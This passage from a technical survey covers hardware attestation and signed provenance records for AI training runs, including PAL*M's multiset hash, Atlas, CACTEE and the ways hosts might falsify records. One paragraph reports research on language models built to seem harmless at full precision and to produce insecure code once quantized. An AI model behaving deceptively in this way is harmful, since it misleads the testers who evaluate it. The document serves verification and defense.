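A genuine quote from the processor and a genuine report from the GPU can still mislead a verifier if they come from different machines. Suppose a builder owns machine A, whose H100 is in confidential mode, and machine B, whose H100 is not. The builder trains on B, where the host operator can alter the weights in the GPU's memory. When the verifier sends a nonce, software on B forwards it to A, and A's GPU signs a valid report. The verifier receives this report along with a valid quote from B's processor, both with the right nonce. The nonce shows that both statements are recent, but not that the processor and the GPU worked together.

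*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a class of attacks that combine valid attestations from different machines. Preventing the attack in this example requires three links in the evidence.

B's virtual machine has to run software that would never forward the request. An approved program would ask its own GPU for a report, find that confidential mode was off, and stop. The builder would have to change the program to get around this, and the change would show in the processor's measurements if they cover the program.

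That program also has to fetch the report and send the training data through the same encrypted session. Otherwise the host could give it one GPU's report and connect it to a different GPU.

Finally, the processor's quote should include a hash of the GPU's report. A simple way to do this would be to set

REPORTDATA = H(nonce ‖ training hashes ‖ H(GPU report)),

where H is SHA-512, whose output is exactly 64 bytes. Anyone with the listed items can recompute the value and compare it with the quote. If someone later replaces the GPU's report with a report from another GPU, the values will differ.

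Including the GPU's report lets the verifier check the GPU independently. If NVIDIA later revokes a certificate, the verifier can also find out which training runs used the affected GPU. A verifier who fully trusted the approved program could do without the report, because the program would not have trained on an unsuitable GPU.

CENSUS instead bound the two statements with an encrypted connection. A server in the virtual machine created a certificate and put its hash in REPORTDATA, along with the client's nonce. After checking the quote, the client connected to the server, confirmed that the server's certificate matched the hash, and received the GPU's evidence over that connection. The client therefore knew that the evidence came from the virtual machine described in the quote, and it sent its workload to the same server.

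This works well for a customer deciding whether to upload private data. It is less useful to a regulator who examines a training record a year later, because the regulator took no part in the connection and cannot confirm what passed through it. To serve the regulator, the quote should include a hash of the GPU's report.

### What combined attestation services add

Intel Trust Authority handles attestation for both the processor and the GPU. Without a combined service, Intel notes, a customer has to use a separate service for each. Software in the virtual machine collects a quote from the processor and reports from up to eight GPUs, then sends them in one request. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. Intel then includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own signed result.

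This makes it easier to enforce a single policy. In another of Intel's examples, one GPU passes and a second fails because its measurements don't match the reference values, so the overall GPU result is negative. A customer could withhold its data until every GPU passed. Intel also supports a local program that replaces the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and information on revoked certificates.

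Putting both answers in one signed file does not show that the two devices worked together, and Intel's sample result has no field for this. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes a common format for combined results on Microsoft's cloud. It proposes an optional field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown. A verifier who relies on this field is trusting the service's method for determining the answer.

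The overall verdict can also omit important details, so a regulator should read the separate entries. In an illustrative result in the July 2026 revision by Kostal and colleagues, the verdict is positive even though the processor's status is "OutOfDate" and the service found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for part of its firmware.

The draft's assumptions fit some training runs badly. The draft treats the hardware as fixed after setup, so anyone who adds a GPU must repeat the attestation. It also assumes that GPUs do not exchange confidential data directly with one another. GPUs training a large model together normally have to do so at every step, because each works on part of the calculation and needs the others' results.

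*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes a single signed statement for a whole server. According to the draft, a verifier currently has to collect a separate signed response from each device and work out how the devices fit together. Under the proposal, a lead component, such as the server's own root of trust, signs one statement containing a single nonce and the hash of every device's evidence, so the verifier could detect a substituted report. The draft does not cover attestation by the customer's virtual machine or prove that a device is physically in a particular server.

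*Proof of Cloud* focuses on physical location, linking the confidential virtual machine's quote to evidence from the platform's TPM so a verifier can tell whether both came from the same physical machine. This makes the cloud provider a second root of trust alongside the processor's manufacturer. As with AICert, that adds little when a laboratory runs its own data center.

These services are designed mainly for decisions made before a job starts. Intel's sample result expires after five minutes, and most training runs last much longer. The certificates for the GPU reference values expire in late 2027, although the GPU's certificate is valid until the year 9999. Anyone who wants to check a training record years later should therefore keep the original quote, the GPU reports and the reference values, as well as the service's result. The format proposed by Kostal and colleagues has an optional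 field for the original evidence.

### What changed with Blackwell

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, mainly improve how training on several GPUs is protected. GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. The first confidential software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode allows several, but Gu and colleagues report that it encrypts only the traffic between processor and GPU, because encrypting NVLink would have reduced performance too much. An attacker who could tap the NVLink connections might therefore read or alter the intermediate results of training.

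Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic as well, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The H100 leaves the contents of its memory chips unencrypted and relies on access controls and on the difficulty of probing chips inside the GPU's package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell model, encrypts this memory too, but the feature could not be tested because no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode.

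The signed evidence has changed less. Intel's sample results from Blackwell GPUs still describe only the device, its firmware and its state. As on the H100, a training system on Blackwell must put the hashes of its data, code and weights in the processor's quote.

Blackwell is also meant to remove the staging buffer. With a newer standard called TDISP, the virtual machine could give an attested GPU access to its private memory, and hardware would encrypt the connection between them. The processor needs matching support, which Intel calls TDX Connect. Software support is still incomplete. Gu and colleagues note that Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted connection and for authenticating devices in February 2026, with more planned. The July draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a field that distinguishes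 the two arrangements, and the GPU in its sample result still uses the staging buffer.

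## PAL*M: signing a training run on a confidential GPU

The processor's quote can include the hashes of a training run, but a program inside the protected environment has to compute them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and Aalto University built such a program, Laminator, which uses only the processor. Some of them later built PAL*M, which also uses a confidential GPU.

### Laminator: training inside an enclave

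*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which are older than TDX and protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The program runs in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system and the host operator can neither read nor change. *LAMINATOR* runs ordinary Python and PyTorch in an enclave through a compatibility layer called Gramine, which includes hashes of the Python code and the PyTorch files in the enclave's launch measurement. A verifier can therefore tell which training program was running.

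The enclave hashes each input file while reading it into its own memory, and training uses that copy. Unlike with AICert, changing a file on disk afterward does not affect the run.

When training ends, the enclave hashes the finished weights. Its results, formatted as a model card entry, link the hashes of the dataset, the training settings, the model's architecture and the weights. The enclave puts a hash of these results in a field of the SGX report that works like REPORTDATA, then obtains a quote. The verifier's program lists the claims that each approved enclave may produce. For example, it rejects a claim about training from an enclave approved only for measuring accuracy.

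Duddu and colleagues trained six small models this way. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time. That maximum was for a network with 12,290 weights, whose job lasted 11 seconds. For an image classifier with 9.2 million weights, they took about 1.2 seconds in a job of more than five hours. By comparison, Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* cites a purely mathematical proof of training that needed about 15 minutes for every training step.

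The percentages are low partly because the training was so slow. The larger of the two text models had just under two million weights, and five passes through 37,500 film reviews took 59 hours.

A GPU would have helped, but SGX enclaves generally don't support the H100's confidential mode, which requires a confidential virtual machine. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) adds that moving in and out of an enclave can be slow, and that full-scale training inside a processor's protected environment is often impractical for large models. Asokan accordingly describes Laminator as limited to small classifiers.

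### From request to quote

PAL*M, first published in January 2026, applies the same idea to a TDX virtual machine with an H100. Its "proof of training" is a record of the run's inputs (the dataset, configuration, architecture and tokenizer) and its output, the trained weights. The record contains hashes of the dataset, configuration, architecture and weights, along with the GPU's attestation token.

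The January definition does not include a hash of the tokenizer, although the matching definition for fine-tuning does. This matters less if the builder converts the text into tokens beforehand, because a different tokenizer would then produce a different dataset with a different hash. The verifier would still need other evidence of which tokenizer the builder used.

A run proceeds as follows:

1. The host starts the PAL*M virtual machine, and the TDX module measures it.
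2. An initiator, who might be the builder or a customer, sends a request with the operation to perform, a challenge value and the inputs. For large files, the request can give a download location or name a dataset that the builder already holds.
3. The host saves the inputs to its disk. The virtual machine loads them into protected memory and hashes what it has loaded.
4. The virtual machine trains the model on the GPU and hashes the finished weights.
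5. The virtual machine places the challenge and the hashes in REPORTDATA and requests a report, which Intel's quoting enclave turns into a signed quote.
6. The initiator sends the quote to the verifier, together with the weights if they are not secret.

The host can still swap the dataset on its disk before step 3, but the record will then contain the substitute's hash. After checking the quote and the GPU's token, the verifier compares the training hashes with reference values from a party it trusts, such as the dataset's publisher.

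Because the verifier takes no part in the run, PAL*M recommends basing the challenge on a timestamp instead of a nonce from the verifier. If the builder supplies the timestamp, it is weak evidence of the date, since the builder could enter any date. For records of a model's answers, the paper suggests that verifiers publish nonces with expiry times. Published nonces would also help date training runs. The measured program receives the challenge before it starts, so a run that used a nonce published in March could not have begun in February.

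The protocol treats the virtual machine's image as a single measured object. Because TDX's launch measurement usually covers only the virtual firmware, anyone deploying PAL*M must ensure the runtime registers cover the disk image containing the Python scripts that do the hashing. Otherwise, a builder could edit the scripts without being detected.

### Fitting the evidence into 64 bytes

Step 5 cannot work exactly as the January protocol describes it, because the REPORTDATA field holds only 64 bytes. The protocol sets the field to the challenge followed by all the input and output hashes, but four 32-byte hashes alone take 128 bytes. The GPU's evidence, with its 64 measurement records, is far longer.

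An implementation therefore has to hash the whole list, including the GPU's token, and put only the resulting hash in REPORTDATA. PAL*M combines two hashes into one this way elsewhere, so the protocol probably omits a step that the software performs.

A record of GPU work without a token should fail the check, which exposes a host that assigned an ordinary GPU to the virtual machine.

### A dataset that stays on the host's disk

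Laminator loads every file into protected memory, which doesn't work when the dataset is larger than the memory. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, and the virtual machine in the PAL*M tests had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training programs commonly leave the dataset on disk and fetch each record when they need it, a technique called memory mapping.

The disk belongs to the host operator. If the virtual machine hashed the whole dataset first and then read it from the disk again for training, the host could supply clean records for the hashing and poisoned ones for the training. The program therefore has to hash each record as it fetches it for training.

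But training normally reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order of its input. Two runs on the same dataset would produce different hashes, and neither would match the one the publisher posted.

### The multiset hash

PAL*M solves this with a multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. The program turns each record b into a number h(b) and multiplies all the numbers together:

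MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b),

where M is the collection of records and M_b is the number of times that record b occurs in it. The multiplication takes place in a finite field. In the simplest case, this means dividing each result by a fixed prime number and keeping the remainder. (The January version printed a sum here while naming the multiplicative method. The later security proof relies on multiplication.)

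A toy version uses the prime 101 and three records whose hashes are 7, 20 and 33. Multiplying 7 by 20 gives 140, which leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 101. Multiplying 39 by 33 gives 1,287, which leaves 75. If the program reads the third record first, 33 times 7 is 231, which leaves 29, and 29 times 20 is 580, which again leaves 75. Every order gives 75 because numbers can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

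If the host replaces the third record with one whose hash is 15, the product is 39 times 15, or 585. This leaves a remainder of 80, so the verifier sees 80 instead of the expected 75. If the host instead withholds the third record and supplies the first one twice, the result is 71, which is also wrong. For two complete passes through the honest dataset, the expected value is the remainder of 75 times 75, which is 70.

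The program needs to keep only the running product in memory, however large the dataset is.

With a prime this small, the host could easily hide a substitution. After replacing 33 with 15, it could also replace the second record with one whose hash is 44, and the product would be 75 again. About one record in a hundred has that hash. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes finding false records whose hashes multiply to the right value about as hard as the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody can solve that problem in practice for numbers of that size.

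### What the hash shows about order

A host could also exploit the fact that order does not affect the product. It could supply record 3 when the program requests record 1, and record 1 when the program requests record 3. The product would still be 75, but the host would have chosen the training order, which affects the final weights.

In the security proof for PAL*M, the program therefore joins each record to the index it requested before hashing the pair. Record 1 under the label "1" still hashes to 7, but under the label "3" it has an unrelated hash. If the two mislabeled pairs hash to 50 and 12, for instance, the product becomes 82 and reveals the swap. The proof shows that a host can get a wrong record past this check only by finding two different collections with the same multiset hash.

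The labels establish that the program received the records it requested, but not the order in which it requested them, since 75 is the correct answer for every order. A builder who controlled the training program could choose an order that steers the model and still obtain the right hash. The verifier's evidence about order comes from the program's measurement. The published code shuffles the records in a known way, and the quote shows that this code was running. If the configuration file also contains the random seed, the file's hash fixes the particular shuffle.

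The method also requires the program to read every record the same number of times. If a run stops halfway through a pass, its hash will not match the hash of the full dataset. For such cases the designers suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check any single record against one stored value. The number of extra hashes needed for each check grows with the dataset, reaching about 20 for a million records.

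### Connecting a training record to a public dataset

A dataset's publisher will probably have posted an ordinary hash of the raw text, while the training record may contain a multiset hash of the text after the builder cleaned and tokenized it. Comparing the two hashes would not show that they came from the same dataset.

PAL*M can sign two further records that link dataset hashes. A preprocessing record links the hash of the raw dataset to the hash of the processed one. A binding record links two hashes of the same dataset made by different methods. To produce it, the program computes both hashes from the dataset and signs them together.

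A verifier can then follow a chain of matching hashes from one record to the next. For example, the records might show that raw text A became tokenized text B, training on B produced weights C, and fine-tuning C on dataset D produced weights E. If the verifier doesn't recognize the first hash, the chain shows only that the model came from some fixed but unidentified dataset. Atlas, a system for organizations that each handle one stage of a model's development, publishes similar records in a shared log.

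The system can also sign a statistic about a dataset without disclosing the data. Duddu and colleagues did this with the distribution of race and sex in census records and face photographs. A hospital could use a signed statistic to show a regulator the makeup of its patient data, but could not use it to show that the data's labels were accurate.

### What it costs to measure a run

The designers tested PAL*M on a server with one Intel Xeon processor and one H100, and averaged each result over five runs. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses.

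Asokan presents the designers' earlier results, which they have since revised. The table gives the time spent on measurement and attestation as a share of the total.

| Operation | Earlier results | Revised results |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 5.66% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning, highest of the three models | 1.35% | 2.27% |
| Dataset operations, data on disk | 63% to 70% | about 38% to 43% |

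In the earlier tests, training GPT-2 with the data in memory took almost six and a half hours, including about four seconds for hashing and signing. Leaving the data on disk cut the memory used for the data from 2.74 gigabytes to 0.04, but computing the multiset hash took 23 minutes. Laminator took 59 hours to train a text model with about a sixtieth as many weights as GPT-2, although on different data.

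Hashing greatly slows dataset operations, such as preprocessing and computing statistics, because they involve little other work. Reporting the overhead as a share of total time makes it look smaller than it is. In the earlier tests, counting the distribution of an attribute took 577 minutes with hashing and 185 without, so hashing accounted for 68% of the total time but made the job take about three times as long. The designers argue that a builder needs to do this only once for each dataset. Their summary figure of less than 11% for "common operations" excludes these jobs.

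A different form of the multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, cut hashing time by 47% in one test. In the simple version tested, the number of attempts needed to convert each record depends on the record's contents. A host could therefore learn something about private data by timing the program, so the designers recommend this version only for public datasets.

Hashing should take a smaller share of the time for larger models, because hashing time depends on the dataset, while training time also grows with the number of weights. An 8-billion-weight model needs roughly 65 times as much computation per token as GPT-2, so on the same GPU the 23 minutes of hashing would be about 0.1% of the run.

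The baseline for every comparison is the same job on the same TDX machine without PAL*M's measurements, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. A builder who moves from an ordinary server would also incur overhead from encrypting memory and the traffic between the processor and the GPU.

### What the formal verification proves

The designers also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program for analyzing security protocols. A user describes each step as a rule and each security goal as a logical statement. Tamarin then searches for any sequence of steps, including an attacker's, that would violate a goal. If it shows that none exists, the goal holds in the model.

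In the PAL*M model, the attacker controls the host's software, the disk and the network. Tamarin proved the goals for four cases, which differ in whether the dataset is in memory or on disk and whether the output is public or secret. When a verifier accepts a quote in this model, the following statements hold:

- The quoting enclave signed the quote, after checking that nobody had altered the processor's report.
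- The host had launched the virtual machine image that the quote identifies.
- The virtual machine had loaded the inputs that the quote identifies.
- The output is the result of the stated operation on those inputs.

The attacker also never learns the secret keys, or the output in the cases where it is secret.

The proof assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable and that the TDX module, the quoting enclave, the software in the virtual machine and the connection to the GPU can be trusted. It also models training as a single abstract function that always returns the correct output for its inputs. The proof therefore rules out a host substituting other weights after training, but not a bug in PyTorch or a script that hashes the wrong file.

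The on-disk cases also depend on the assumption that two runs with the same multiset hash read their records in the same order. Tamarin does not prove this. The designers refer to a proof by hand, but that proof shows that the right record arrived for each index, not that the records were read in the same order. The assumption holds in the Tamarin model because the program there always reads records 1, 2, 3 and so on. In real training with shuffling, two runs can have the same multiset hash but different weights, so the verifier still has to rely on the measured code for the order.

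PAL*M assumes that the GPU is assigned when the virtual machine starts and never changes. The proof doesn't cover a host that reassigns the GPU partway through a run, although the encrypted session should make the swap fail. The threat model also excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory.

### Attacks during the run and training on many machines

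As with AICert, the quote would not reveal an attacker who exploited a flaw in the software inside the virtual machine after startup.

*Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), a master's thesis by PAL*M's lead designer, acknowledges this limit. It gives the example of an attacker who corrupts a model's weights in memory after the system has started. The thesis proposes a second system, EVOLVE, which modifies a machine learning program so that its memory accesses pass through a monitor. The monitor checks that only the proper part of the program changes the output. Chantasantitam tested EVOLVE on a program that chooses which classifier should handle a request, a much smaller job than training.

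PAL*M's tests used a single GPU, so they also don't show how to sign a large training run. PAL*M leaves proofs for distributed training to future work. The multiset hash is well suited to distributed training because machines can hash their records separately and multiply the results. If one machine reads the records with hashes 7 and 20 and another reads the record with hash 33, their results are 39 and 33, and multiplying them gives the expected 75. But a hash of the dataset provides no evidence that the intermediate results the machines exchange came only from machines running the approved program.

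## Atlas and CACTEE: certificates that follow a model from stage to stage

*PAL*M* describes records of single operations, but a model usually goes through several before anyone uses it. One team cleans the data, and another uses it to train a model from scratch (pretraining). A second company may fine-tune the model, and a third may compress it to fit on smaller machines. Every stage produces a new file with a new hash, so a training record for the pretrained weights doesn't match the file that people eventually run.

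### The compressed file that people run

People who run a language model on a laptop usually download a quantized copy, in which a program has rounded each weight from 16 bits to about four. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer may sign the original weights, but someone else usually publishes the quantized file. That publisher's signature would not show that they quantized the weights honestly.

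Even properly performed compression can change how a model behaves. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained language models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after ordinary quantization. For insecure code, the attack made a difference of 88.7 percentage points. A record of the compression would not flag such a model, since nobody tampered with that stage, but a safety tester could at least see from it that the tested file and the released file are different.

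Compression takes little computation, so a verifier could also repeat it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded the compiler and processor settings needed to repeat the compression exactly. For four repositories, they worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another.

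*Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for building software inside protected hardware, explains the trade-off between repeating a build and checking hardware-signed evidence. Repeating the build requires less trust, while checking the evidence takes less work but requires trusting the hardware. Repetition looks like the better choice for compression once publishers disclose their settings, but it is too expensive for pretraining.

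### Three records in a chain

Suppose a builder cleans a dataset, trains a model on it and compresses the model, and protected hardware signs a record of each stage. Each record contains the hashes of that stage's input and output files, plus the hash of the previous record. The table shortens each hash to two characters.

| Stage | Input file | Output file | Previous record | Hash of this record |
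|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 3f | 81 | none | c4 |
| Training | 81 | 5a | c4 | 9e |
| Compression | 5a | d7 | 9e | 22 |

The verifier works backward. The downloaded model hashes to d7, so the compression record applies to it. That record leads to the training record through 5a and 9e, and the training record leads to the data preparation record through 81 and c4.

Suppose the builder secretly fine-tunes the model before compressing it. The fine-tuned weights have a different hash, say b6, and the compression record lists b6 as its input. The training record lists 5a as its output, so the verifier can see that a stage is missing. Changing b6 to 5a in the compression record would invalidate its signature.

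The hash of the previous record also helps detect a swapped record. Suppose the raw text included 300 pirated documents, which the cleaning program removed. The builder could later delete those documents from the raw text, run the program again, and get the same output file, 81, with a second genuine record. Showing only the second record would hide that the builder ever had the documents. PAL*M would not distinguish the two records, because it joins records by matching file hashes. Here, though, the training record contains c4, the hash of the first cleaning record, and the second has a different hash, say 7b. The builder would have to repeat the training to make the new record fit.

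A chain can also be consistent but lack a required stage. If the builder skipped a safety filter, for example, the remaining records would still fit together. The verifier therefore needs a list of the stages to expect.

Tests need similar treatment, because they produce a result rather than a file for the next stage. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) links a certificate for building a program to a certificate for testing it by requiring both to contain the same source code hash. This prevents a developer from presenting another program's good result as their own program's. The developer can still run many tests and show only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which tests they require.

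### How Atlas records each stage

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this kind of chain to models that pass through several organizations. A builder might buy data from one company and pay another to train the model, and either company could cheat. The training company could, for example, shorten the run to save money.

In Atlas, which comes from Intel Labs, each host operator runs a program called an attestation client alongside its stage:

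1. The client hashes every input and asks a verification service to check it. The service compares the hash with a reference value, checks the signatures and hardware evidence in the input's record, and follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires.
2. The stage runs in a confidential virtual machine while the client tracks changes to the data, settings and weights.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs a record with a key generated in the protected hardware. The record includes the hash of the record for each input that passed the check.
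4. The client sends the signed record to a log that verifiers can read.

Checking inputs before each stage can stop a bad file early, but many files have no signed record. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that can admit a file, block it, or, if the evidence is incomplete, quarantine it for a person to examine. They have not yet tested the gate.

### What a public log adds

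The builder in the earlier example could repeat all three stages, produce a new, consistent chain, and throw away the old one. A public log makes this harder to hide because it is append-only, meaning new records go at the end and nobody can change or delete an old one without leaving evidence.

Atlas builds the log as a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one root hash remains. As *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) explains, changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who has the published root can detect the change. Adding an entry also changes the root, so the log must supply a short proof that the new tree still contains the old one.

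The Atlas prototype extends Rekor, the log of the open-source signing project Sigstore. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how Rekor records signing events for anyone to check. According to Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide*, which covers a tool based on Atlas, Rekor stores a record's hash, signature and certificate but not its full contents, so a verifier still has to get the record from the builder, who might refuse.

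The log also can't force anyone to submit a record. Atlas assumes the log's operator is honest. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different readers, who would notice only if they compared the roots.

### What the Atlas tests covered

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two models. They took BERT, a small language model by current standards, from fine-tuning to deployment. They also fine-tuned BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, using versions based on two language models with about two billion weights each. Each training example for the reranker contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant text.

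Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating records. The time to check a model grew in proportion to its size, and saving earlier results cut that time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and give no table of running times, so the overhead of a longer run is hard to predict.

The GPU's work is outside the protected boundary. Atlas protects data transfers between the processor and the GPU but leaves fuller coverage to confidential GPUs. As with AICert, a host operator could therefore alter the weights before the software hashes them. Every later record would correctly refer to the altered file, so the chain would not reveal the change.

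An attack on the software inside the virtual machine would pass down the chain in the same way. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding evidence to Atlas's records from EVOLVE, the memory monitor that Chantasantitam's thesis proposed. In the paper's tests, EVOLVE roughly doubled the time that requests to small neural networks took on average, but added only 7% for decision trees. It can't detect writes that happen on a GPU, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for most training.

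Intel Labs has released part of the design as an open-source tool, *Atlas CLI*, and describes version 0.3.0 as unstable and unsuitable for production. Hardware attestation is optional, and users manage their own signing keys. Without hardware attestation, a record is only the builder's own claim, and the public log would preserve that claim even if it were false.

Turning on the hardware option ties the signature to a particular confidential virtual machine. But Spoczynski's *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance and Transparency* describes the tool as creating the record after a stage such as fine-tuning has finished. Hashing a dataset at that point doesn't show that the training program used it.

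### How CACTEE signs a certificate

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system from Nokia Bell Labs for owners who want to prove something about a private dataset or model without publishing it. A controller in an SGX enclave creates, attests and administers a confidential virtual machine with an H100, where the heavier computation runs. In the tests, both ran on Azure, and the virtual machine used an AMD processor.

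The owner checks the controller's quote, then uploads the files and a program to run on them. The program might count the images in a dataset, test a model or, in principle, train one. A service in the virtual machine hashes the program and its inputs, then runs the program without network access. The program has read-only access to the inputs and writes its results to a separate folder. The service hashes the results and sends all the hashes to the controller, which signs them as a certificate.

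AICert limits the builder to one training program, whereas CACTEE can accept any program because its own service does the hashing. But the owner's program could ignore the dataset and copy out weights that the owner had hidden among the input files, and every hash in the certificate would still be correct. The verifier therefore has to obtain the program, check its hash against the certificate, and read it. The program can fetch other software while the service prepares it, so the verifier should also check that the program's instructions specify exact versions of that software.

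A verifier can check a certificate years after the enclave that signed it has ceased to exist. When the controller starts, it creates a key pair inside the enclave and puts a hash of the public key in its quote. The quote shows that the matching private key belongs to an enclave running the published controller code. The controller signs certificates with that private key. The verifier matches the public key to the quote and then checks the certificate's signature. One quote can support many certificates, whereas PAL*M obtains a new quote for each operation.

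The certificate includes the controller's quote but not the virtual machine's quote or the GPU's report, so the verifier has to trust that the controller checked the other hardware. The verifier also can't use the certificate to find out whether NVIDIA later revoked the GPU's keys.

A CACTEE certificate can connect stages by including the certificates of its inputs. For example, a certificate for trained weights could contain the dataset's certificate. Akkus and Rimac make this optional, so a verifier who wants the full history has to require it.

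CACTEE's twelve example certificates include six for datasets, three for models and three for software. Testing a language model with 135 million weights on a benchmark of science questions took about 65 minutes and 119 watt-hours. Counting licenses and comment languages in a collection of Rust and Swift code took almost three hours and 198 watt-hours. None of the twelve was for a training run, so the examples don't show how well CACTEE works for training. They also don't show how much time and energy the protection adds, because the figures are for whole jobs and there was no unprotected run for comparison.

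### Where a job ran and how much energy it used

Nobody can tell from a finished model where it was trained or how much electricity the training used, so Akkus and Rimac record both during training. They note that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can restrict where an organization processes data.

The controller collects four kinds of evidence about location. It records the region requested from the cloud provider and the provider's description of the machine, both of which depend on the provider's honesty. It checks databases that match internet addresses to places, although cloud companies' internal networks can make these unreliable. It also has the virtual machine measure how long signals take to reach servers in known locations.

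For this last measurement, the virtual machine contacts one randomly chosen server in each city. It measures several round trips to each server, keeps the shortest time, and reports the fastest servers, for example the top 20. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a genuine round trip of 5 milliseconds places the machine within 500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect route could have caused the delay.

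A host operator could exploit this by sending all the machine's traffic through a distant relay. If the relay is in Dublin and a round trip between it and the machine takes 20 milliseconds, a server in Dublin might reply in 21 milliseconds and still appear to be the closest. The delay is suspicious, since a machine in Dublin should get a reply in about 1 millisecond. A host that forged the server's replies could hide the delay, though Akkus and Rimac point out that encrypted connections to the servers would prevent the forgery. Even without cheating, the method can choose the wrong country if the machine is near a border or its country has no suitable server.

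The energy figure is also an estimate, because the virtual machine lacks direct access to the hardware's power sensors and measuring from outside would mean trusting the host. CACTEE instead uses CodeCarbon, an open-source program that combines readings from chip makers' software with published hardware specifications. The total includes the energy used to upload files and prepare the program as well as to run the computation. The controller's signature protects these estimates from later changes but does not make them more accurate.

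### What hardware adds to a platform's signature

AIBoMGen, a training platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, creates records of model training without security hardware. A worker program trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs with SHA-256, and produces an AI bill of materials in the CycloneDX format. The platform then signs this record with a single key pair that it manages itself. Producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had taken 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Each record covers one training run, and linking records into a longer history remains future work.

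Customers can't falsify the record, because they don't hold the signing key or control the worker. The platform's operator does both, and could replace the worker with one that leaves part of the training data out of the record. Someone who stole the key could sign records for training runs that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing its key. That would help prevent theft, but the operator could still use the device to sign a false record.

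Attestation addresses this problem by tying the key to a particular program. If someone altered CACTEE's controller, its quote would contain a different measurement, so a verifier would know not to trust certificates signed with the altered controller's key.

SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a draft standard for systems that build software, divides such protection into levels. At level 1, users trust the whole platform, including its cloud provider. Level 2 adds evidence from a virtual TPM that the machine started with the expected software, but still requires full trust in the cloud provider. Level 3 uses a confidential virtual machine to protect the running build from most of the provider's software and administrators. Physical attacks remain a risk, as do side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing.

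AIBoMGen is closest to level 1, AICert to level 2 and CACTEE to level 3, judging by whom the verifier has to trust. Vandendriessche and colleagues designed AIBoMGen so that its worker could later run inside protected hardware and keep the same record format. They expect that running it there could also let customers submit their own training code, which the platform currently forbids.

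## Checking an ordinary GPU's work from a trusted processor

AICert runs on ordinary GPUs but can't detect tampering with the weights in GPU memory. PAL*M closes that gap with a confidential GPU, which many data centers don't have. Another option is to leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU and have a confidential virtual machine control the run and check the GPU's work. Atlas also leaves the GPU outside its protected boundary, but it doesn't check the GPU's work.

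*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, published in September 2026 by researchers in Singapore, describes a system of this kind. The system certifies that a builder trained a model with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any particular result.

### Why a builder might leave out the noise

A gradient lists how much each weight should change to reduce the model's error. Differentially private training computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, averages all the gradients and adds random noise. The limit keeps each record's influence small enough that the noise hides it.

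The noise also makes the model less accurate. In one of the designers' tests, an image classifier was right 92% of the time without privacy protection and 53% of the time with a strict privacy guarantee. A builder therefore has a motive to promise to add the noise and then leave it out.

### How the processor and the GPU divide the work

The confidential virtual machine acts as a trusted core. It holds the random seeds, the official copy of the weights, the optimizer state (running averages that help set the size of each update) and the checking program. The GPU computes the gradients, shrinks the long ones and averages them. Each training step goes as follows:

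1. A seed from the core determines which records belong to the step's batch.
2. The GPU sends the core the average gradient for that batch.
3. The core ends the run if the average is longer than the limit, which an honest average cannot be.
4. The core makes a secret random draw and, with probability p, queues the step for recomputation.
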